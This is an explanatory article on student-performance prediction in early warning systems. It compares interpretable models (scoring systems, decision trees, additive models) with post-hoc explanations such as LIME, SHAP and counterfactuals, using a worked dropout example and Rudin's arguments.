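# Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations for predicting student performance

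## How schools and universities predict student outcomes

A student performance classifier sorts students by predicted outcome, such as passing or failing a course, or graduating or dropping out. Schools and universities fit these models to the records of past students and then apply them to current ones. The model usually runs inside an early warning system, which regularly flags students predicted to fail or drop out so that staff can act. Often the staff member who acts is a counsellor, which here means anyone who advises students individually, such as a school counsellor, academic adviser or study adviser.

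Researchers disagree about what sort of model should predict student outcomes. Some models are simple enough that a counsellor could see how much four weeks of absences raised a student's risk score. Others combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow, and a separate program then generates an explanation for each prediction. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. Defenders of the complicated models reply that an explanation after the fact can be good enough. Other researchers build neural networks whose structure people can at least partly read.

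The dispute matters to flagged students because the right response depends on why the system flagged them. Suppose a college's system flags a first-year student and an adviser calls her. If missed classes raised her risk score, the adviser can ask why she is missing them. If an unpaid tuition bill raised it, the financial aid office is a better first contact. If the attendance record is wrong, someone should correct it. An adviser who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart, and a confident but false explanation may be worse, since it sends the student to the wrong office.

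### How many institutions use them

About half of US public high schools (52%) had an early warning system in the 2014–15 school year, according to a 2016 U.S. Department of Education report on a survey of 2,142 schools. The survey counted any system that used student data to identify students at risk of dropping out, whether or not it contained a statistical model. More recently, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reported that 61% of 806 US teachers of grades 6 to 12 worked in a school that used student data to predict such things as who might drop out or who was ready for college. Of the 1,018 parents in the same project, 56% were concerned about the practice. The 52% and 61% don't show a trend, because one is a share of schools and the other a share of teachers. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) also describes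 early warning systems as widespread, because much of the software in which schools and states keep student records now includes one.

The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 54% of US colleges used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early and 55% used it to predict enrolment and retention, while 17% did not use it for student success at all. More colleges, 72%, had early alert tools, so some alerts presumably come from instructors or fixed rules rather than predictions. These percentages are uncertain because only 130 of the 2,379 technology chiefs who received the questionnaire answered it, and their colleges may not be typical.

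Colleges are investing in these tools nonetheless. *Big Data on Campus* (Bird et al., 2021), published in Education Next, cites estimates that 1,400 American institutions had invested in predictive analytics, at a cost of $300,000 a year each. In the autumn of 2026, Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out an AI platform to about 46,000 students, according to *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026). The college wants to offer students tutoring as soon as they get a poor grade.

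### From student records to a flag

The inputs to a model are called features. Most school systems start with attendance, behaviour and coursework, known in the field as the ABCs. In the U.S. Department of Education survey, 92% of the schools with an early warning system collected attendance for it, 91% course grades and 79% discipline incidents. Some also included circumstances outside the classroom, such as homelessness (44%), involvement with the criminal justice system (43%) and pregnancy or parenthood (31%).

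Colleges can add the traces that students leave in learning software. Georgia State University's system monitors hundreds of indicators for every undergraduate, among them fewer logins, missed quizzes and late tuition payments, and generates tens of thousands of alerts a year, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*. Anido-Rifón (2026), in *Beyond Grades*, used 26 features from learning and assessment platforms to predict five things that a teacher can still do something about during the semester, missing assignments and procrastination among them. (The predictions in that study are quantities, where a classifier's are categories, but a cutoff turns any quantity into a flag.)

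Deciding whether to include race, income or disability is harder. Montana's state system leaves them out so that the score does not depend directly on circumstances outside a student's control. But when Bird's team removed demographic features from models for Virginia's community colleges, accuracy hardly changed, because the remaining features carried much of the same information. For example, Black students there had an average grade of 2.13, compared with 2.63 for everyone else, so a model that uses grades will still rate Black students as less likely to graduate.

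To train a model, analysts need students whose outcome they already know. The Virginia study used 331,254 students who first enrolled between 2007 and 2012. The team counted students as graduates if they had earned any college-level credential within six years, and 34% had. A fitting procedure then searched for the combination of features that best separated graduates from non-graduates. Because analysts must wait for outcomes, the training data is always somewhat old. With a six-year outcome, even the most recent students in the data started college at least six years before anyone could use the model.

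The model typically outputs a probability, and every student above a chosen threshold is flagged. Montana uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The features are attendance, in-school suspensions, credits, grades and recent transfers between schools. Montana labels students who score above 0.15 "at risk" and those who score 0.35 or more "extremely at risk".

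These thresholds are low. If the scores are accurate, about 80 of every 100 students flagged with a score of 0.20 will not drop out. Such a threshold makes sense if missing a future dropout is much worse than having an unnecessary conversation with a student. People have to make that judgement, because it can't be determined from the training data.

### Precision, recall and AUC

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students will drop out, and that at a given threshold a model flags 250 students, including 150 of those 200. Precision is the share of flagged students who have the outcome, here 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of students with the outcome whom the model flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The model therefore flags 100 students who will not drop out and misses 50 who will. It is right about 850 students overall, only 50 more than a model that flagged nobody.

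Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other:

| Threshold | Students flagged | Future dropouts among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
| Middle | 250 | 150 | 60% | 75% |
| Low | 400 | 180 | 45% | 90% |

A college with two advisers might have to use the threshold in the top row, while one that sends automatic emails can use the one in the bottom row. Researchers usually report the AUC, also called the c-statistic, to compare models without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who has the outcome above a randomly chosen student who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Analysts often consider a model good if its AUC is at least 0.8. In the invented school, pairing each of the 200 students who drop out with each of the 800 who stay gives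 160,000 pairs. If a pair counts as half right when both students fall between the same two thresholds, the model in the table gets the equivalent of 140,000 pairs right, an AUC of 0.875.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is. The same model, with its middle threshold, might be used at a school where only 40 of 1,000 students will drop out. If it still catches three quarters of them and wrongly flags one in eight of the others, it will flag 30 students who will drop out and 120 who will not. The AUC is the same, but precision has fallen from 60% to 20%.

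The AUC also depends heavily on how analysts prepare the data. In the Education Next study, a plain linear regression reached 0.76 on the full student records. It reached 0.81 after the team truncated those records to resemble those a college holds on current students, and 0.88 with more detailed features.

Clausen and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Balfanz and Byrnes, who concluded that between a fifth and a third of flagged students graduate without any intervention. Such false alarms are hard to count in a working system because a student who graduates thanks to a mentor's help looks the same in the records as one who would have graduated anyway.

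### What the predictions decide

Offering support is the mildest use, though the support isn't always optional. In the U.S. Department of Education survey, a counsellor was mainly responsible for monitoring the system in about a third of the schools that had one. The data typically led to a meeting of teachers and administrators (85% of those schools) or with parents (83%). But 62% of the schools also assigned students to credit recovery courses, where they make up missed credits, and 61% assigned them to mandatory tutoring.

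Using predictions to steer a student's choice of course or programme is more serious. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 21% of colleges used predictive analytics to recommend courses and pathways. An adviser who sees that students with similar records rarely finish a nursing degree may talk a student out of nursing. If the prediction was wrong, nobody will find out, because the student will not have tried the degree.

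In admission and placement, a low score can keep an applicant out of a programme or put a new student in a remedial class. It is unclear how common these uses are, as Flaherty and Custer's survey lists neither. About a quarter of the colleges (26%) used predictions to "optimize" financial aid, and Nevada has used risk scores to decide which pupils bring their schools extra state funding. A pupil may never learn that such a score exists, let alone get a chance to dispute it.

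*Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats educational decisions in general as high-stakes because learners are typically minors and the effects of unfair treatment accumulate over years. That seems right for placement and funding, but it seems exaggerated for an offer of tutoring, unless being flagged can itself harm the student.

Labelling a student "at risk" can, at least in principle, make a poor result more likely. Bird and her co-authors warn that the label could weaken a student's sense of belonging on campus, which helps keep students enrolled, though they did not measure this effect. The concern is greater because the models flag students from underrepresented groups more often, and some of those students already doubt whether they belong. A teacher who sees "extremely at risk" next to a name may also expect less of that student or suggest the easier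 maths course.

The opposite harm is that students miss out on support they need. Clausen and colleagues describe students who get no help because staff expect them to graduate, and who then drop out. Students with no history of bad behaviour are especially easy to overlook, and finding them is a large part of the case for early warning systems. But these systems also miss students, such as the 50 in the invented school, and a low risk score may reassure a teacher who would otherwise have worried. Bird (2023), in *Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, judged the types of model in use reasonably accurate but said that their success in a college depends on several other considerations. Whether flagged students end up better off is a separate question, and some of the evidence on it comes from Wisconsin's statewide early warning system.

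### Two senses of "black box"

Critics often call these systems black boxes, which can mean that a model is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps it secret. A model can have one of these problems without the other. Even if a university published every number inside a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, nobody could trace by eye how it scored one student. A vendor could also sell a formula short enough to fit on an index card and refuse to show it to anyone. According to the Education Next study, private companies operate most of the machine-learning models in higher education and disclose little about the data or the method. Choosing a simpler model doesn't solve this unless the vendor also agrees to disclose how it works.

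Designers constrain the form of an interpretable model so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Examples include logistic regression with a handful of features, as in Montana, and additive models, which sum a separate effect for each feature. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model as complicated as it was. After training, a separate method such as LIME or SHAP produces an account of a prediction, for instance that absences did most to raise a student's score. The fidelity of this account is how closely it matches what the model actually computes. A counsellor cannot easily check fidelity, because an unfaithful explanation can sound just as sensible as a faithful one.

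## How interpretable models and post-hoc explanations work

In an invented example, a school uses a model that predicts dropout from whether a student has poor attendance and whether she has failed a course. Real models use more features, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. The predicted risk is 20% for a student with neither problem, 30% for one with only poor attendance, 40% for one who has only failed a course, and 70% for one with both. The school flags every student with a predicted risk of 50% or more, including Lena, who has both problems.

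Lena's risk is higher than the separate effects would suggest. Poor attendance alone adds 10 percentage points and a failed course alone adds 20, which would bring her to 50%. The other 20 points come from having both problems at once, which statisticians call an interaction. Some interpretable models would show the interaction to her counsellor, but others are too simple to include it, and some post-hoc explanations hide it.

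### Weights and point scores

The weights in a logistic regression, the kind of model Montana uses, are easiest to read as factors that multiply the odds, meaning the chance of dropping out divided by the chance of staying. At Lena's school, a student with neither problem has a 20% risk, or odds of 0.25. One problem raises the risk to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 1.71, and the other raises it to 40%, which multiplies them by 2.67. For a student with both problems, logistic regression applies both factors, giving odds of 0.25 × 1.71 × 2.67 = 1.14, or a 53% risk. A logistic regression that got the other three kinds of student right would therefore underestimate Lena's risk by 17 percentage points. An analyst could fix this by adding a feature for students who have both problems, but would first have to suspect that the problems interact.

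Such a formula is readable only if it is short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can follow a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is visible.

A scoring system is a short formula whose weights are small whole numbers, so a counsellor could add up a student's points on paper. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) gives an example from criminal justice with five yes-or-no items about age and past arrests. Four items add a point each, and release from prison at 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of a new arrest within three years, 1 means 50%, and 4 means 95.3%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

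Rudin reports that scores made by rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tend to be inaccurate. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the arrest score, instead searches directly for whole-number weights between −10 and 10, with a penalty for every item in the score. The search is large because even ten candidate features allow about 17 trillion possible sets of weights.

### Decision trees and rule lists

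A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree for Lena's school could start with whether the student has failed a course and then, on both branches, whether she attends poorly. Its four leaves would hold 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. Nobody has to specify the interaction, because a tree can hold a different prediction for every combination of answers.

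A rule list is a tree with all its branches on one side. The software tries the rules in order, and the first one that fits gives the prediction. In Rudin's example, again on arrests, an algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

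The rules in a decision set have no order, and the model flags a student if any rule applies to her. Even if a school's set had hundreds of rules, the explanation for flagging a student could be a single rule, such as "failed a course and missed more than 15 days".

The suitable model family depends on the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends trees, rule lists and decision sets for categorical variables that interact in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous measurements, such as hours or grades, that interact at most in pairs. Scoring systems suit settings where people need to memorise the model.

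### Trading error against size

A tree can always fit its training data better by adding leaves, until nearly every student has a leaf of her own. Such a tree is hard to read and usually predicts badly for new students, so analysts add a penalty for size. Let *f* be a candidate model from some family, such as trees, and let *n* be the number of students in the training data. The aim is to find the *f* with the lowest value of

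(number of students that *f* misclassifies) / *n* + λ × size(*f*)

For trees, the size is usually the number of leaves, as in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019). *MurTree* (2020) traces the idea to the 1984 book on CART, which is still one of the standard methods for growing trees.

Lambda (λ) is the amount of training error an analyst would accept to make the model one leaf smaller. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 students, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 10 mistakes. Suppose a three-leaf tree misclassifies 180 students and an eight-leaf tree misclassifies 140. At λ = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21 and the large one 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, so the analyst would choose the small tree because its score is lower. At λ = 0.005, the scores are 0.195 and 0.18, so the analyst would choose the large tree. Analysts can try several values on students left out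 of the training data, but how much accuracy a school should give up for a smaller tree is partly a matter of judgement.

Counting every mistake equally can be a problem when the outcome is rare. If 40 of 1,000 students drop out, a tree with a single leaf that predicts no dropouts has an error of 4%. With λ at 0.01, it scores 0.05. A six-leaf tree would score at least 0.06 even if it made no mistakes, so the procedure would select the single-leaf tree. Users can choose how the formula measures error, so an analyst can avoid this by counting a missed dropout as, say, ten mistakes.

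Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 7,220 full trees two questions deep, about 760 million three questions deep, and about 5 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁸) four questions deep. Rudin and colleagues note that full tree optimisation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Numeric features such as attendance make the search harder because each possible cut-off becomes another yes-or-no feature.

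CART avoids the search by being greedy. It picks the question that best separates the students, does the same within each branch, and never goes back to replace a bad question. It may pass over a feature that matters only in combination with another, because that feature can look useless at the top of the tree. On a small standard test problem, CART produced a 16-leaf tree that was right on 69.4% of new cases, while the optimising algorithm GOSDT found a 9-leaf tree that was right on 73.2%. The typical difference is smaller. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which greedy trees were less accurate by 1 to 2 percentage points on average and by up to 10 points on some datasets.

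Optimising algorithms save time by ruling out whole groups of trees. In the example above, once the software has found a tree that scores 0.21 at λ = 0.01, it can skip every tree with 21 or more leaves, because their size alone adds at least 0.21 to their score. It can use similar reasoning to reject a first question without trying every tree that begins with it. CORELS used this approach to find the best rule list for Rudin's arrest data in under a minute. In 2021 the best tree algorithms could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Babbar and colleagues have since made the search over 100 times faster, with almost no loss of accuracy, by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves.

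The same algorithms can list every tree that is nearly as good as the best one. This list is called the Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines it by a percentage margin. If the best score is 0.21 and the margin is 5%, the set contains every tree that scores up to 0.2205, including the eight-leaf tree above. A school could then choose among those trees for other reasons, such as whether a tree uses discipline records.

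### Additive models

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so the tenth absence raises the log of the odds by as much as the first. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Risk might barely change over the first five absences, climb steeply over the next ten and then level off. In symbols,

g(risk) = β₀ + f₁(attendance) + f₂(grades) + …

where β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one feature, and g converts a probability into the logarithm of the odds. Some additive models also include terms such as f₁₂(attendance, grades) for pairs of features that interact. People can read a pairwise term as a coloured grid, with attendance along one side and grades along the other. Terms for three or more features are much harder to draw, and designers usually leave them out.

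*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used version, the explainable boosting machine. It starts with a flat curve for each feature. The software fits a very small decision tree using only attendance, adds a fraction of the result to the attendance curve, then does the same for grades and each remaining feature. It repeats this cycle, thousands of times if necessary. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features makes little difference. The software also detects pairs of features that interact and adds terms for the most important pairs. After training, each curve works as a lookup table. To score a student, the software looks up one number per term, adds them and converts the total into a probability.

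*Exploring Factors Affecting Student Learning Satisfaction during COVID-19 in South Korea* (2024), for example, used an explainable boosting machine to relate students' circumstances to their satisfaction with their learning.

For Lena, an additive model with a pairwise term would start at 20%, then add 10 percentage points for attendance, 20 for the failed course and 20 for the combination, giving a risk of 70%. Without the pairwise term, the model could not give all four kinds of student the right risk. A real model would add log-odds, but percentage points make the arithmetic easier to follow. The interaction is still present on the log-odds scale, as the logistic regression that stopped at 53% shows.

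Even this reading depends on the convention of measuring every effect from a student with neither problem. Many programs measure effects from the average student instead. If the school has equal numbers of all four kinds of student, the average risk is 40%, and the same prediction is written as 40 + 10 + 15 + 5 = 70. The model's predictions are identical, but the interaction looks much smaller. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a model with interactions can always be split into terms in more than one way. A counsellor therefore needs to know what the starting value represents.

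Experts can also edit an additive model. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), an engineering paper, proposes training the most accurate model first and then removing terms that experts can't justify, which may reduce accuracy. A school could, for example, remove a term if its curve showed risk falling as suspensions rose.

### Explaining a finished model

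Most post-hoc methods only need to give the model inputs and collect its predictions, so they work equally well on a neural network or a random forest with hundreds of trees.

The simplest methods describe the model as a whole. Saqr and López-Pernas, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Education*, demonstrate permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the students and measures how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling attendance doesn't make the predictions worse, the model isn't relying on it much. In their model, which predicted grades from online activity, contributing to forums was among the most important features. The model accounted for only about 41% of the variation in grades, so the ranking shows what that model relies on but is weaker evidence about what produces good grades. A partial dependence plot is a related tool. To draw one for attendance,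 the software sets every student's attendance to 60%, averages the predictions, repeats this for 70%, 80% and so on, and plots the averages.

A counsellor talking to one student needs an explanation of one prediction. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, tried five such methods on neural networks that predicted success in online courses from 42 measures of behaviour per week, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered. Three of the five were LIME, a version of SHAP, and DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals. (Some neural networks, including the InterpretCC model in Swamy (2025), *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, are meant to make such methods unnecessary.)

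### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single student:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the student's record, for example with some features switched from her values to typical ones.
2. It runs the original model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. It weights each copy by how similar it is to the real student.
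4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a handful of features.
5. It reports the weights of that linear model as the explanation.

Ribeiro and his co-authors choose the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the student x, L is the disagreement between f and g on nearby copies of x, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g. The formula for choosing a small tree also adds an error to a penalty for size, but it measures error against what happened to real students, while LIME measures it against the original model's predictions. If the original model is wrong about Lena, a good LIME explanation will reproduce the mistake.

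Lena has only four possible copies, since each of her two problems can be present or absent. Suppose LIME draws all four equally often and halves a copy's weight for each change from her record. The best-fitting linear model then gives about +23 points for attendance and +33 for the failed course, and it puts Lena's own risk at 68% instead of 70%. If the weights don't fall with distance at all, the effects are +20 and +30. If they fall very steeply, the effects approach +30 and +40. The original model is the same in all three cases. The analyst or the software's default setting sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the list of feature weights doesn't show what size was used.

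With more features, LIME can't try every copy and has to sample, so two runs can give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that arises when LIME fits its linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that no linear model will describe the original model well if the original is highly nonlinear even close to the student. LIME can at least measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies and show the user the result. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies.

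### SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its players. Each feature's share is how much the prediction changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the student's features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put this rule, LIME and several other methods into a single framework.

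With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Attendance adds | Failed course adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance first | 10 (from 20 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| Failed course first | 30 (from 40 to 70) | 20 (from 20 to 40) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

SHAP therefore gives +20 for attendance and +30 for the failed course. Whichever feature comes last gets credit for the whole interaction, and averaging gives each of them half. The general formula for feature i is

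φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i. F is the set of all features, and |S| and |F| are the numbers of features in S and F. v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the student's own values and the others are unknown, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the average prediction when feature i joins the group. The fraction with the factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1) is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. For Lena, that share is one half for both possible groups.

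Most models cannot run with features missing, so the usual way to compute v(S) is to fill the gaps with values from other students and average the predictions. Lundberg and Lee's simplest version treats features as independent, so it can create unlikely students, such as one who never logs in but submits every assignment. The number of feature groups is also a problem, since a model with 26 features, as in Anido-Rifón's study, has about 67 million of them.

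Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, samples some of the groups and fits a linear model much as LIME does, but with different weights. These weights force the linear model to match both the starting value and the actual prediction for the student, here 20% and 70%. LIME's linear model gave 68% for Lena. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This proof gives SHAP a firmer basis than LIME's choice of weights, but SHAP values still don't fully describe the model, because a sum of one number per feature can't represent an interaction.

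Bordt and von Luxburg worked out exactly what happens to the interactions. Take any model, write it as a sum of single effects, pairwise effects, three-way effects and so on, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (all pairwise effects that involve i) + ⅓ (all three-way effects that involve i) + …

Lena's attendance gets 10 + ½ × 20 = 20, and her failed course gets 20 + ½ × 20 = 30. In an additive model without interactions, every term after fᵢ in the formula is zero, so SHAP loses nothing and recovers the model's own curves. When Bordt and von Luxburg ran Kernel SHAP on such a model, the values fell almost exactly on the true curve. SHAP recovers the curves even when features are correlated, if it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. If it instead draws only on students who share the known features, the features must be independent. An extended version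 of SHAP that also reports pairwise interactions would give Lena's counsellor the original +10, +20 and +20.

SHAP values, like the additive model's terms, depend on the starting point. Lundberg and Lee start from the average prediction. In a school with equal numbers of all four kinds of student, that average would be 40%, and Lena's values would be +12.5 and +17.5 percentage points. A counsellor comparing two schools' explanations could easily mistake a difference in the comparison group for a difference between the models.

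### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation for Lena would be something like "with good attendance, you would not have been flagged". Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which looks for several of these at once. The software starts with a few random records and adjusts them in small steps, up to 5,000 of them, to make the following total as low as possible:

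(average penalty for a wrong prediction) + λ₁ × (average distance from the student) − λ₂ × (diversity)

The penalty falls to zero once a record is safely on the other side of the threshold, so turning Lena into a perfect student wouldn't reduce it further. For numerical features, the distance is the size of the change divided by how much that feature typically varies. For categories, it is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it doesn't. Diversity is higher when the records differ more from each other, and a pair of identical records scores 0. In the experiments, λ₁ was 0.5 and λ₂ was 1. After the search, the software undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the prediction stays on the desired side. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) similarly describes the aim as a minimal change that alters the prediction and preferably involves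 few features.

Two such changes exist for Lena. Changing her attendance from poor to good gives a risk of 40%, and removing the failed course instead gives 30%. Both changes are valid because they bring her risk below 50%, and they are equally close to her actual record because each alters one fact. The two resulting records differ from each other in both facts, which gives the pair a diversity score of 0.75. If a search returned only one of them, the choice would be arbitrary.

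The choice matters to Lena, who can start coming to class but can't undo a failed course. DiCE lets the user specify which features may change and by how much. If the user doesn't let the failed course change, only the advice about attendance remains. The best advice often depends on things outside the data. Rudin objects that a useful counterfactual should be the easiest one for the person, and that nobody can know which one that is without asking them. If Lena misses class because she works nights, retaking the course in the summer may be easier than attending more.

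DiCE's search needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does. Mothilal and his co-authors tried it on data about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all the records it returned changed the prediction, even when they requested ten at a time. The more varied records differed more from the original person's record, so more varied options can mean larger changes.

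### What each output reveals about the model

A counsellor who has the whole tree or additive model can work out the prediction for any student. She can see that better attendance would lower the prediction for Lena from 70% to 40%, but only from 30% to 20% for a student with no failed course. She can also see what the model leaves out, such as a recent death in the family, and allow for it.

SHAP values don't let her do this, because different models can produce the same ones. A second school's model might have no interaction at all:

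| Model | Neither problem | Attendance only | Failed course only | Both | Lena's SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's school | 20% | 30% | 40% | 70% | +20, +30 |
| Second school | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | +20, +30 |

Better attendance would clear Lena's flag at her own school, but at the second school it would leave her at 50% and still flagged. A counsellor who sees only +20 and +30 can't tell which is the case. If she subtracts 20 from 70 to guess the effect of better attendance, she will be wrong about Lena's own school by 10 points. A value of zero can also mislead because, as Bordt and von Luxburg note, a feature can take part in several interactions that cancel out. SHAP does give the counsellor a complete division of this one prediction, which can help her spot an odd feature or a mistake in the record.

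LIME's weights describe the model only for students similar to the one being explained. The version that gave Lena's two problems weights of +23 and +33 would predict 11% for a student with neither problem, but the model predicts 20%. So the counsellor shouldn't use Lena's explanation for her classmates, or for Lena herself once both problems are gone.

A counterfactual names a change that would be enough to alter the prediction. It is exact about that change because, as Mothilal and colleagues point out, it comes from running the model itself, not a simplified copy. But other changes might also be enough, and a list of changes alone doesn't show how far above the threshold Lena was or how far below it she would end up.

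Even a complete and accurate explanation of the model does not explain why students drop out. In the income data, the changes DiCE generated for earning more included getting married, presumably because married people in the data had higher incomes. Changing one feature without the others can also produce an impossible person, such as someone who earns a higher degree and becomes younger. Mothilal and his co-authors propose filtering out such cases with rules about cause and effect. Better attendance would lower Lena's score in the model, but whether it would make her more likely to graduate depends on why she has been missing class.

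## The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin argues for interpretable models using examples from courts, hospitals, lenders and an electricity grid, not schools. But her argument is mainly about tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, and most student records are like this, with columns such as absences or credits earned. The argument is weaker for essays or video, because a single word or pixel means little by itself.

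### Accuracy on structured data

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she writes, neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (sums of many small trees) often predict no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. She blames the myth partly on reviewers, who often reject papers that report little or no gain, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. She also points out that a chart by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Only comparisons on student records can show whether she is right about students.

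An interpretable model may even end up more accurate, because people can spot mistakes in it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again.

Something similar could happen in a school. Suppose an additive model shows that risk falls once a student has more than 30 absences. A counsellor might remember that the office marks students on a term abroad as absent, and the analyst could then correct the records. But a partial dependence plot of a black box might reveal the same oddity, and Rudin comes close to granting this. She describes a neural network for X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which described the equipment, not the patient.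 She says an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

### Explanations that are wrong or incomplete

Rudin's best-known objection to post-hoc explanations is that any explanation simple enough to be useful must differ from the black box for some students. If it matched for every student, the school could use the explanation as its model instead of the black box. When an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of students and the school flags 400, about 40 of them may get a wrong explanation, and the counsellor won't know which 40.

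The argument that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model is convincing when the explanation is a simple model meant to imitate the whole black box. It applies less well to methods that explain a single prediction, whose explanations are more incomplete than wrong. A counterfactual explanation correctly describes how a particular change in the inputs would alter the prediction, and SHAP values can add up exactly to the student's predicted score.

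Matching the predictions isn't enough either, because an explanation can match them using different features from the model's. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The same mistake is possible with student data. Black students at Virginia's community colleges had lower average grades, so an imitation model that included race could use it to reproduce many of the original model's flags, even if the original used only grades. SHAP avoids this error if it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, because a feature the model never uses then gets a value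 of exactly zero. Rudin would rather call imitation models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Incomplete explanations can identify which features matter without showing how the model uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps of the areas a neural network relied on. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A note that "attendance and grades mattered most" is just as uninformative, because it could accompany a very high or very low risk score.

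### Knowledge from outside the database

Counsellors often know things that aren't in any database, and Rudin argues that a black box makes this knowledge hard to use. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it is missing from the score.

Suppose Lena missed school because of a death in her family. The model has already raised her predicted risk because of the absences, so a counsellor who raised it again because of the death would be counting the same trouble twice. An additive model would show the counsellor how much the absences had added to her risk, but a score of 70% or a list of features without their contributions would not.

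Complicated models also need more inputs, so there are more chances for error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter from a survey. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a survey contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For a model with five features, such as Montana's, the chance would be about 5%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the danger for students. Schools take most features from existing records instead of typing them in again, and one wrong entry among 130 will usually change a score less than one wrong entry among five. But a counsellor can check five entries with the student in a minute, and nobody will check 130. If the school adds an explainer, its staff also have a second model to troubleshoot.

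### COMPAS and CORELS

Rudin's main example compares COMPAS with the three-rule list that CORELS produced. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error. The rule list is free to use, while COMPAS requires an expensive licence.

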